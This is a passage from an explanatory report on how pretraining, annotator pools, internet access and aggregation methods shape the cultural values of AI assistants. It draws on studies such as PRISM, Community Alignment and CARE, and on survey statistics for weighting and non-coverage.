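Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause of the lean, since people in WEIRD societies write so much of what is online, but they did not test this. Qi and colleagues found that a country's internet freedom statistically explained part of the link between its wealth and its closeness to the model, while the share of its people who were online did not. Freer countries may contribute more candid text, but they may also supply more annotators, and Qi and colleagues say they could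 not separate these two explanations.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the explanation, partly because the Chinese models also fell in the self-expression half. That result is weak evidence against it, because Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text.

The best evidence that pretraining matters comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a reward model on each using the same preference data. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. Across 54 such prompts and ten reward models, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words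 about relationships.

The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap. Preference data therefore change a reward model's values, but the model starts with values inherited from its base model. The experiment explains why two models differ, but since both base models come from American companies, it does not explain why so many models lean the same way.

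*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with questions from American opinion polls. The models with only pretraining were closer to the views of moderate and lower-income Americans, while those trained on feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and better-off Americans. The tuned models also represented people over 65 poorly. This pattern fits what OpenAI published about its annotators, who were mostly graduates and included nobody over 65, but it fits the outlook of the researchers who wrote the instructions just as well. Because some of the tuned models had learned from example answers as well as preferences, the comparison cannot show which step caused the shift.

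Ryan, Held and Yang made a similar comparison across countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). They found that the usual training procedures created disparities between English dialects and in how well models reflected opinions around the world, but improved performance in several languages.

Newer studies test the model after each stage of training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B as it became Tulu 3, an assistant whose intermediate versions are public. At each stage, the model answered a survey as people from 12 countries, based on a description of about 60 words for each person. Ziaei divided the spread of the model's answers by the spread of the real people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the two sets of answers were equally varied.

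| Stage of training | Five WEIRD countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Before any further training, the model portrayed people in both groups of countries as a little too varied. Training on example answers made the portraits too alike, and the effect was much stronger for Nigerians or Indonesians than for Britons or Germans. Preference training then changed little. The test covered only six questions, all asked in English, and it measures how varied the model's portraits are, not which values the model favours. The gap between the two groups of countries was almost absent in a smaller Qwen model, so it depends partly on the base model.

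Bhatia and colleagues found the same order of importance in their open-ended test. They trained Llama and Qwen models first on example answers and then on preference data. One set of examples raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Another set instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The researchers describe the effect of preference training as minimal. That seems right for abortion, where stances stayed nearly the same even after training on Anthropic's early preference data, which came mostly from American crowdworkers. But it understates some other results, such as those on climate change, where two of the three preference-training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points.

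They attribute the small changes to the candidate answers. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style or length but take much the same stance. If both answers about the job abroad tell the user to follow their own ambitions, and one is clearer, annotators in Lahore and Los Angeles will probably choose the same one. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of 21 leading models.

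To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and labelled one side as preferred. Direct preference optimisation now raised support for immigration by 53 points. Standard reinforcement learning still barely changed it, though lowering the penalty β allowed larger shifts. Annotators can therefore strongly influence a model's values, but only if developers show them answers that differ in values and use training that lets their choices change the model.

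Annotators still matter, because the examples that made the Llama model so neutral came from conversations with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had itself trained on human feedback. An annotator's judgement, or a rule in the labelling instructions, can shape one model's answers and then influence the next model trained on them. Studies of the preference stage alone will miss this indirect influence.

### Isolating the annotators' share

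None of these before-and-after comparisons changed only the annotators. An experiment that did would start from a single model already trained on example answers. Annotators in two countries would judge the same pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair expressing different values. In each country, half the annotators would follow a company's rules and half would use their own judgement. The researchers would then train a separate assistant on each of the four sets of choices, using the same number of choices and the same β.

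Suppose the researchers give all four assistants new questions about family conflicts, and count how often each one advises the user to reach a decision with the family. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Instructions | American annotators | Pakistani annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rules | 30% | 36% |
| Own judgement | 34% | 52% |

In this example, changing the annotators shifts the result by 6 points under the company's rules and by 18 points without them. A company that replaced its annotators but kept its rules would see little change, and might wrongly conclude that Americans and Pakistanis want the same advice.

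The researchers would also need to know how much two assistants differ by chance. They could split each country's annotators into random halves and train an assistant on each half, much as Lee and colleagues compared national panels with random ones. If assistants from the same country typically differ by 5 points, the gap of 6 is weak evidence of a real difference, while the gap of 18 probably reflects the annotators. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would show whether the result depends on pretraining, as Christian and colleagues' results suggest it might. Another experiment could keep the preference data fixed and vary who writes the example answers, since training on example answers had the larger effect in most of Bhatia and colleagues' tests.

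## Who leaves no feedback at all, and can statistics make up for them?

A company that recruited annotators in Pakistan online and in English would still miss most Pakistanis. Worldwide, about 2 billion people do not use the internet, and many more are online but do not use the products whose user ratings are used in training. Statisticians can correct a lopsided sample to some extent, and some researchers hope to use AI models to simulate the missing people's answers. Both methods need real answers from at least some of those people.

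### Counting absent people

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are not (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The 2 billion include babies and small children, so fewer than 2 billion adults are offline.

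Most offline people live within range of a mobile network. At least a 3G network covers about 97% of the world's population, so even if everyone outside its range is offline, they make up only about 250 million of the 2 billion people offline. Cost keeps many of the others offline. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

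Reading is another barrier. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* cites UNESCO's figure of 739 million adults and young people without basic literacy in 2024, two thirds of them women. Adult literacy is 88% worldwide but 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*.

To count as literate, a person only has to read and write a simple sentence about daily life. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), meeting this standard does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or read health instructions. Comparing two long answers about a tax problem is harder still, so the 739 million are only some of the people who could not do an annotator's work in any language.

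Women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*. GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, interviewed more than 16,000 people face to face in 14 countries and modelled the rest. It found that 65% of women use mobile internet, which, given a relative gap of 12%, implies that about 74% of men do. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figures are 35% and about 47%. The share of women there who use mobile internet has risen by half since 2017, but the population has grown so much that the number who don't has also risen, from 211 million to 226 million.

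People whose main language is rarely written are the hardest to count. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists more than 7,000 and has estimated that roughly 3,000 of them are probably unwritten. Most of these have few speakers, many of whom also know a larger language, so the number of languages exaggerates how many people are shut out. Still, language itself seems to matter. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

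The table lists the main counts. The figure for men comes from GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026).

| Group | Number | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2 billion | All ages, worldwide, 2026 |
| Without basic literacy | 739 million | Aged 15 and over, worldwide, 2024 |
| Women not using mobile internet | 810 million | Aged 18 and over, low- and middle-income countries, 2025 |
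| Men not using mobile internet | 595 million | Aged 18 and over, low- and middle-income countries, 2025 |

Adding these numbers would count many people two or three times. For example, a woman in rural Niger who cannot read and has never been online belongs in the first three rows. The 2 billion also include nearly all of the 1.4 billion adults in the last two rows, except some who go online only on a computer.

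Illiteracy and lack of internet access tend to go together. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2021) shows that African countries with more rural populations tend to have both lower literacy and fewer internet users. Illiteracy is partly a cause of the lack of access, since people in GSMA's surveys name poor literacy and digital skills as a main barrier to going online, along with the price of a handset. The number of people who lack basic literacy, internet access or both would be 2 billion if everyone without basic literacy were offline, and 2.74 billion if none of them were. The true figure is probably much closer to 2 billion, though some people who cannot read use voice messages and video.

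Because of this overlap, simple recruitment quotas can fail. A company could fill its quota of women with graduates in Lagos and its quota of villagers with men who own smartphones. Its sample would have the right shares of women and villagers but include no illiterate village women.

### Online but unheard

Users' ratings can also be used in training, so it matters who the users are. Companies do not appear to publish where their ratings come from, and the nearest substitute is data on where people use the products. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The global share grew by 1.5 percentage points that quarter, and even if it has kept growing at that rate, most people who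 are online still do not use a product they could rate.

It is unclear whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and finds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that growth since July 2023 has been fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. These findings can both be right. If use rises from 1% to 3% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, it triples in the first and grows by half in the second, but the gap widens from 19 points to 27.

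A country's total number of users is also a poor guide to how well its average person is represented. India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. Only the United States had more, but India had about an eighth of the users and more than a sixth of the world's population.

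Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. In September 2025, the result was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. If people everywhere rated the same share of their conversations, the average working-age Singaporean would supply 23 times as many ratings as the average working-age Nigerian.

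According to Anthropic (2026), income per person explains most of this unevenness. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, examined the same data and found that income does not reliably predict Claude use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The contrast in use between the richest and poorest countries still holds.

Users in poor countries also differ from most people around them. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used the same Claude data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in each country. In developing economies, virtually all the savings came from a small group of professionals. Because the estimate is of money saved rather than the number of users, it probably understates how many students and shopkeepers use the product. But it suggests that user ratings from poor countries,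 like paid annotation, come disproportionately from educated people.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's users now have typically feminine names. Women could still make up a very small share of users in the countries with the fewest users, because those countries barely affect the global figure.

Some places are missing even from the usage data. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, but leaves out those where it has too little data or does not operate. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Many people in China use Chinese assistants, so their ratings can reach Chinese developers but not American ones.

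### Why a bigger sample does not help

A pollster's margin of error allows for luck in who happened to be picked, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-coverage is a different problem: the way of recruiting cannot reach part of the population at all, so a larger sample contains more of the same kinds of people. The error it causes is

error = missing share × (figure for covered people − figure for missing people)

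Suppose that 25% of a country's adults are offline, and that 60% of online adults but 30% of offline adults prefer answer A on the question about the job abroad. The true figure for the country is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. An online survey would give 60%, 7.5 points too high.

Increasing the number of online respondents from 1,000 to a million cuts the margin of error from about 3 points to about 0.1, but the 7.5-point error from leaving out people who are offline remains. The larger survey therefore makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate. A random sample of only 44 people from the whole country would typically be off by about as much as the survey of a million.

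The same 30-point difference matters much more where few people are online:

| Place | Share offline (ITU) | Online survey | True figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 7% | 60% | 57.9% | 2.1 points |
| World | 24% | 60% | 52.8% | 7.2 points |
| Low-income countries | 68% | 60% | 39.6% | 20.4 points |

In the low-income countries, the online survey picks the wrong winner.

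Training can then enlarge the error. In the ideal case from the first section, with even starting odds and a β of 0.25, an assistant trained on preference data that favour answer A by 60 to 40 gives answers like A 84% of the time. With the true split of 52.5 to 47.5, it would do so 60% of the time, so an error of 7.5 points in the data becomes an error of 24 points in the answers.

All of this depends on the 30-point difference, which is invented. If offline people have the same preferences as online people, the error is zero however many are missing. Their preferences may be nearly the same on questions such as whether a summary is clear, but this seems less likely on questions involving family or religion. An online survey cannot measure the difference because it includes no offline people.

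The survey can set limits on the national figure, using a method that the economist Charles Manski developed. If no offline person in the first example preferred answer A, the national figure would be 45%, and if all of them did, it would be 70%. The survey's 60% therefore doesn't show that most people in the country prefer A. In the low-income countries, the limits are 19% and 87%, which is hardly better than having no survey.

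### What weighting can and cannot do

When a sample contains too few people from some group, pollsters give each of them more weight. For example, a survey might have 950 urban and 50 rural respondents in a country where half the population is rural. Each rural respondent then gets a weight of 10 and each urban respondent a weight of about 0.53, so that each group contributes half of the result. If 60% of the urban respondents and 30% of the rural ones prefer answer A, the raw figure is 58.5% and the weighted figure is 45%. The weighted figure is the better estimate as long as the 50 rural respondents are representative of the rural population.

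The cost is precision, because half of the result now depends on 50 people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each respondent's weight. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 5,263, or about 190. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 7. If all 50 villagers come from the same village, even 190 is too high, because neighbours tend to think alike.

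The formula also shows that money for more interviews is better spent on rural people. Interviewing another 50 of them would raise the effective sample size from 190 to 362, while interviewing another 950 urban people would raise it only to 195.

In AI training, a developer can apply weights by making some annotators' choices count more when fitting the reward model. This requires recording each annotator's group alongside their choices. Weighting also makes some annotators' mistakes count more. With the weights above, a villager's mistake would affect the reward model as much as the same mistake made by 19 city dwellers.

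As the number of rural respondents falls, the weight on each one grows. With 999 urban respondents and one rural respondent, the rural weight is 500 and the effective sample size is 4. With no rural respondents, the weight would be 500 divided by zero, which is undefined, and no other weight could add rural answers to the total.

Pollsters can account for a missing group only by letting other people stand in for it. In the earlier example, where 25% of adults are offline, suppose that none of the offline people finished school. A fifth of the online people didn't finish either, and 45% of that fifth prefer answer A, compared with 63.75% of the online people who did finish. The online survey finds that 60% prefer A overall. If the researchers weight by schooling, the online people who didn't finish school will also represent the offline people, and the estimate falls from 60% to 56.25%.

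That halves the error, from 7.5 points to 3.75. The rest remains because early leavers who are online still differ from those who are not (45% against 30%). Weighting by more traits, such as age, region and religion, might reduce it further. But whatever traits are used, people with smartphones may still answer differently from similar people without them, and researchers cannot measure the remaining error from an online sample.

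### Simulated respondents

Some researchers propose to fill the gap with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as members of a group. A researcher might describe a 52-year-old widow who farms millet in northern Nigeria, speaks Hausa and has never used the internet, then ask the model which of two answers she would prefer. This costs almost nothing and can cover thousands of questions, too many for a real person. A better argument for the method is that pretraining text includes ethnographies, court records and interviews with people who have never been online, so a model may have learned something about them that no online sample contains.

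In the best-known early success, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys, and the model's predicted votes closely matched the participants' own. This was an easy test, because the descriptions included each person's political party and few subjects have been written about as much as American elections.

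Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, gave ChatGPT descriptions of World Values Survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. ChatGPT simulated people from rich, Western and English-speaking countries more accurately than others, and was most accurate for the United States. Its accuracy also varied with people's education and social class, which suggests it may simulate poor farmers badly.

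That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but training a model into an assistant can make the people it simulates too alike, especially those outside WEIRD countries, as Ziaei found with Tulu 3.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this loss of variety "flattening", in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers varied too little, and often resembled what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say about themselves. The researchers suggest this happens because text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns to connect a group's name with writing about the group. For example, aid agencies and journalists have probably written most of the text that mentions Hausa-speaking widows.

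Flattening is especially harmful in preference data. Suppose villagers split 70 to 30 over two answers, but 1,000 simulated villagers split 95 to 5. One model produced all 1,000 responses, though the dataset may look like the views of 1,000 people. A reward model trained on it will treat a disputed question as almost settled.

Even so, an inaccurate simulation can improve an estimate. Researchers who rely on an online survey in effect assume that offline people would answer as online people do. In the running example, that means assuming 60% of offline people prefer answer A, when the true figure is 30%. If the model predicts 45%, the national estimate moves from 60% to 56.25%, closer to the true 52.5%. Even if it predicts 10%, because it has learned a caricature of villagers as hostile to personal choice, the national estimate is 47.5%, which is 5 points too low instead of 7.5 points too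 high. But if it predicts 90%, the national estimate is 15 points too high, twice the original error. Researchers cannot tell whether the simulation has improved the estimate or made it worse without interviewing people offline.

Using a model to simulate offline people is also circular. The model learned about them mostly from text that online people wrote, and annotators from the covered population may have shaped its answers since. If these sources share a mistaken view of villagers, the simulated villagers will tend to confirm it. Training the next model on the simulated choices passes the mistake on, and someone may later use that model to simulate the same villagers. Checking one model against another helps little because they learned from much of the same text.

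Existing surveys allow a better check. The World Values Survey interviews people face to face in many countries, so its samples include offline people, and its questionnaire covers how often respondents get information from the internet. Researchers could select the respondents who never do, simulate their answers, and compare these with the real ones. The same data would give a rough idea of how much offline people's values differ from online people's in the same country, which is the unknown part of the non-coverage formula. However, the published results may be in the models' training data, so unpublished questions would be a fairer test. The survey questions are also about general values, and two people who both say that family is very important may still prefer different advice about a job abroad.

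Simulated answers are most defensible when researchers use them to supplement a small number of real interviews. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe the statistical method in *Prediction-powered inference*. Suppose interviewers question 100 offline people and 30% prefer answer A, but a model simulating the same 100 people predicts 45%. The model's figure is 15 points too high, so the researchers subtract 15 points from its estimate for the whole offline population.

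The gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. In a later refinement of the method, the 100 interviews are worth at most about 133 if the simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, and about 104 if the correlation is 0.2. With no interviews, the researchers' estimate for offline people is just the model's uncorrected prediction.

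## What changes when more kinds of people are asked?

Since late 2023, several projects have collected judgements of AI answers from a much wider range of people than early annotator pools did. Their results confirm that the choice of people affects which answers are preferred. They also show two problems that adding annotators does not solve. The candidate answers may all express the same outlook, and training usually combines everyone's choices into one score.

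### Different people pick different winners

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings reflect the participants' own standards rather than a company's.

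When the researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others, the order depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced unstable rankings. The rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr, an open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, so regional differences may come partly from what people ask about. But participants who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

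The researchers also simulated a company letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for everyone else than representative groups did. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for non-white people. The average rating across all users can therefore rise while a minority's experience gets worse.

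No model came close to being everyone's first choice. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Its share would have been lower against all 20 rivals at once. The models are obsolete, but a better model would not necessarily do better on this measure, because its rivals would have improved too.

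In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

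The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on the ratings of liberals and of White participants scored nearly 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservatives and of Black participants. This is probably because people who readily call an answer emotionally aware give the model less to correct, and it does not show that conservatives or Black Americans want a colder assistant.

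### Local knowledge

Annotators from other cultures also know things that a model does not. When asked whether it is bad to give someone 40 yuan in a red envelope, Llama 3.1 8B replied that this was not necessarily bad and had little to do with the envelope. A native Chinese speaker would know that 40 yuan is an awkward gift because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture for *CARE*. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers then trained four small models on pairs of answers, the best-rated and worst-rated for each question. The models' average scores rose by up to 29%, and the data usually worked better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. GPT-4o did the scoring, but its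 scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers.

Guo and colleagues conclude that this training improves models that already contain knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Their results only partly support this. On Chinese culture, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B started with similarly low scores, 3.8 and 3.5. Llama rose to 4.9, the largest relative gain in the main comparison, while Mistral reached only 3.6. Llama may have contained more knowledge of China than its first answers showed, so a low starting score does not mean that training will fail.

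The project taught customs more than contested values. Guo and colleagues left out questions such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, and kept ones such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Partly for this reason, the annotators agreed closely, and nine people could supply the main ratings. Two well-informed Arabs can report what most Arabs consider good manners at dinner, but they cannot represent Arab opinion on the niqab.

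### When no answer fits

Annotators can choose only from the answers on the screen. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers mostly at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a devout annotator's choice shows only which secular reply they dislike least. Recruiting more devout annotators would only add more choices of this kind.

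To find out how often this happens, the researchers commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing, and chose between four answers to each in their country's language (Hindi or English in India). For most prompts, two answers expressed opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as traditional and secular-rational values. A third was balanced, and the fourth was Llama's normal reply.

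People's choices were spread widely over the map in all five countries, but the 21 models' own answers to the same prompts were not. In English, nearly all of the models' answers fell in the corner that combines secular-rational with self-expression values. Only 41% of people made choices that were, on average, at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring model on each axis. The rest were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model tested.

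The scoring probably exaggerates the models' lean somewhat. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced one, and an answer that was even slightly more secular got the full secular score. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Candidate answers therefore seem to be most alike in English, the language of nearly all the early preference data.

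Developers usually produce candidate answers by running the same model several times with some randomness. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the outlook. Generating more answers would help only slowly. If the answers were independent and every prompt were alike, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of individual answers expressed traditional values, and an annotator would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one.

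The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". Although the instruction did not name any values, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but did not do so by default.

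To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answers closest to one set of values, such as traditional ones, for the prompts in PRISM. They then trained Llama models on the choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers fit those values better than the old ones. With ordinary candidate answers, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the trained models won about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

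GPT-4o did both the choosing and the judging, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a completely single-minded annotator, and real people are less consistent. But if a model trained on ordinary answers doesn't learn traditional values even when every choice favours them, it is even less likely to learn them from a mixture of real people's choices.

The researchers then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree, which they can't do with most earlier preference data. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers can tell, for example, whether someone picked a religious answer for its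 faith or for its warmth.

### When training averages the choices

Even if developers solve this problem and annotators see one answer for each outlook, training can still lose information in their choices. In the example from the first section, 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer answer 1, and a pool that is 90% group A gives that answer a lead of 1.05. If a company tries to be fair by recruiting equal numbers from both groups, the choices split evenly and the lead is zero.

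A lead of zero does not mean that the assistant will find an answer that suits both groups. It means that training has no reason to favour either one. The table shows how often users would get the answer they prefer, given even starting odds and a β of 0.25:

| How the developer trains | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, annotators 90% from group A | 79% | 21% |
| One model, equal numbers from each group | 50% | 50% |
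| A separate model for each group | 80% | 80% |

If the two groups have the same number of users, the balanced pool satisfies no more people than the skewed one did and only spreads the dissatisfaction evenly between the groups. That may well be fairer, but most members of group B would probably expect more from being included.

The model's starting odds also matter, because training with a perfectly balanced annotator pool leaves them unchanged. If pretraining made the model give answer 1 in 90% of cases, a balanced pool would leave it at 90%, and group B would be almost as badly off as before. The developer could then truthfully say that its annotators were balanced, even though its assistant still favoured group A.

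Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide agreement. Some Malaysians would say their country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did. Others would say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Many people might accept either answer, but a comparison would make them pick one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 Malaysians to mark each answer separately as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts, based on Malaysian online discussions, had three candidate answers and was judged by three people.

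On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each won approval from at least two of the three judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. In one example, a user asked about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against the user's career.

The 79% is close to what independent ratings would produce. The participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each rating were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would have two or more answers with majority approval. The figure therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that their reasons differ by culture. The study's evidence for cultural differences comes from the participants' written explanations and a few examples, and 20 people are too few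 to compare Malaysia's ethnic groups.

Chua and colleagues also did not train a model. Standard training makes the less popular answer rarer, whereas a method that keeps only the winning answer would delete it.

### Alternatives to a single average

One remedy is to train a separate model for each group. The best evidence that this can work comes from Ali and colleagues, whose models picked up differences between groups, but only of a few percentage points. Agreement within each group was modest, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Separate models helped a lot in the example above because the groups were so far apart. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B preferred answer 1, separate models would raise the share of satisfied users only from 50% to 55%. Judgements of offensiveness vary far more between individuals than between countries, so a model for each country would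 probably fail many people in that country.

Personalisation avoids this problem by adapting the assistant to each user. No model in PRISM was the top choice more than 45% of the time, which suggests that there is much to gain. Community Alignment also tested a simple form of personalisation by putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt. This steered the models better when the examples came from negatively correlated answers. However, those examples again came from GPT-4o applying one value consistently, and none of these studies measured whether personalised assistants satisfied real users. Future studies will have more data per person, since the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

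Personalisation also helps only after the assistant has learned something about the user. New users get the default, and so does anyone who shares a phone or uses the assistant through a public service without an account, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences the default should follow.

Voting rules address that decision directly. Suppose 60 annotators prefer an answer that follows the user's wishes about the job abroad, 40 prefer one that follows the parents' wishes, and all 100 rank a compromise second. In pairwise comparisons, the first answer beats each of the others 60 to 40. If the annotators instead approve every answer they find acceptable, and each approves their top two, the compromise wins with 100 votes. A rule designed to protect whichever group is served worst would also choose the compromise.

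The Malaysian data are tentative evidence that such compromises exist. The answers labelled C, some of which balanced the competing views, were the single winner on only 14 of the 107 prompts but had majority approval on 73. The count of 14 depends partly on how ties were broken, since 44 prompts had no outright winner. In the YouGov survey, the typical person's choices also averaged out near the middle of the map, but so would the choices of someone who picked traditional answers on half of the prompts and secular ones on the other half, without ever wanting a balanced answer.

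Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings. They trained models to be less toxic and measured how far toxicity fell:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The last result may reflect only a lack of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. A lack of data cannot explain why averaging did so much better than using one person's rating, because both methods leave one rating for each answer. An average keeps some information about how strongly the minority objected, which a majority vote loses.

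Averaging worked well here because lower toxicity is a goal most people share, even if they disagree about how toxic a given answer is. It would not work on a question where groups want opposite things. The test also measured only toxicity, as scored by an AI model, so it does not show whether people in the minority preferred the resulting assistant.

### Asking about the rules

Some developers have asked the public how assistants should behave in general. OpenAI first gave grants to outside teams, then ran its own survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. Three of the four answers were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, which partly addresses the problem of candidate answers being too similar.

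OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The survey's 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it may seem. Participants agreed with an AI model's interpretation of the Spec and never read the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. An average can also hide large differences between countries. If the Americans agreed 94% of the time and everyone else 73%, the overall figure would still be 80%.

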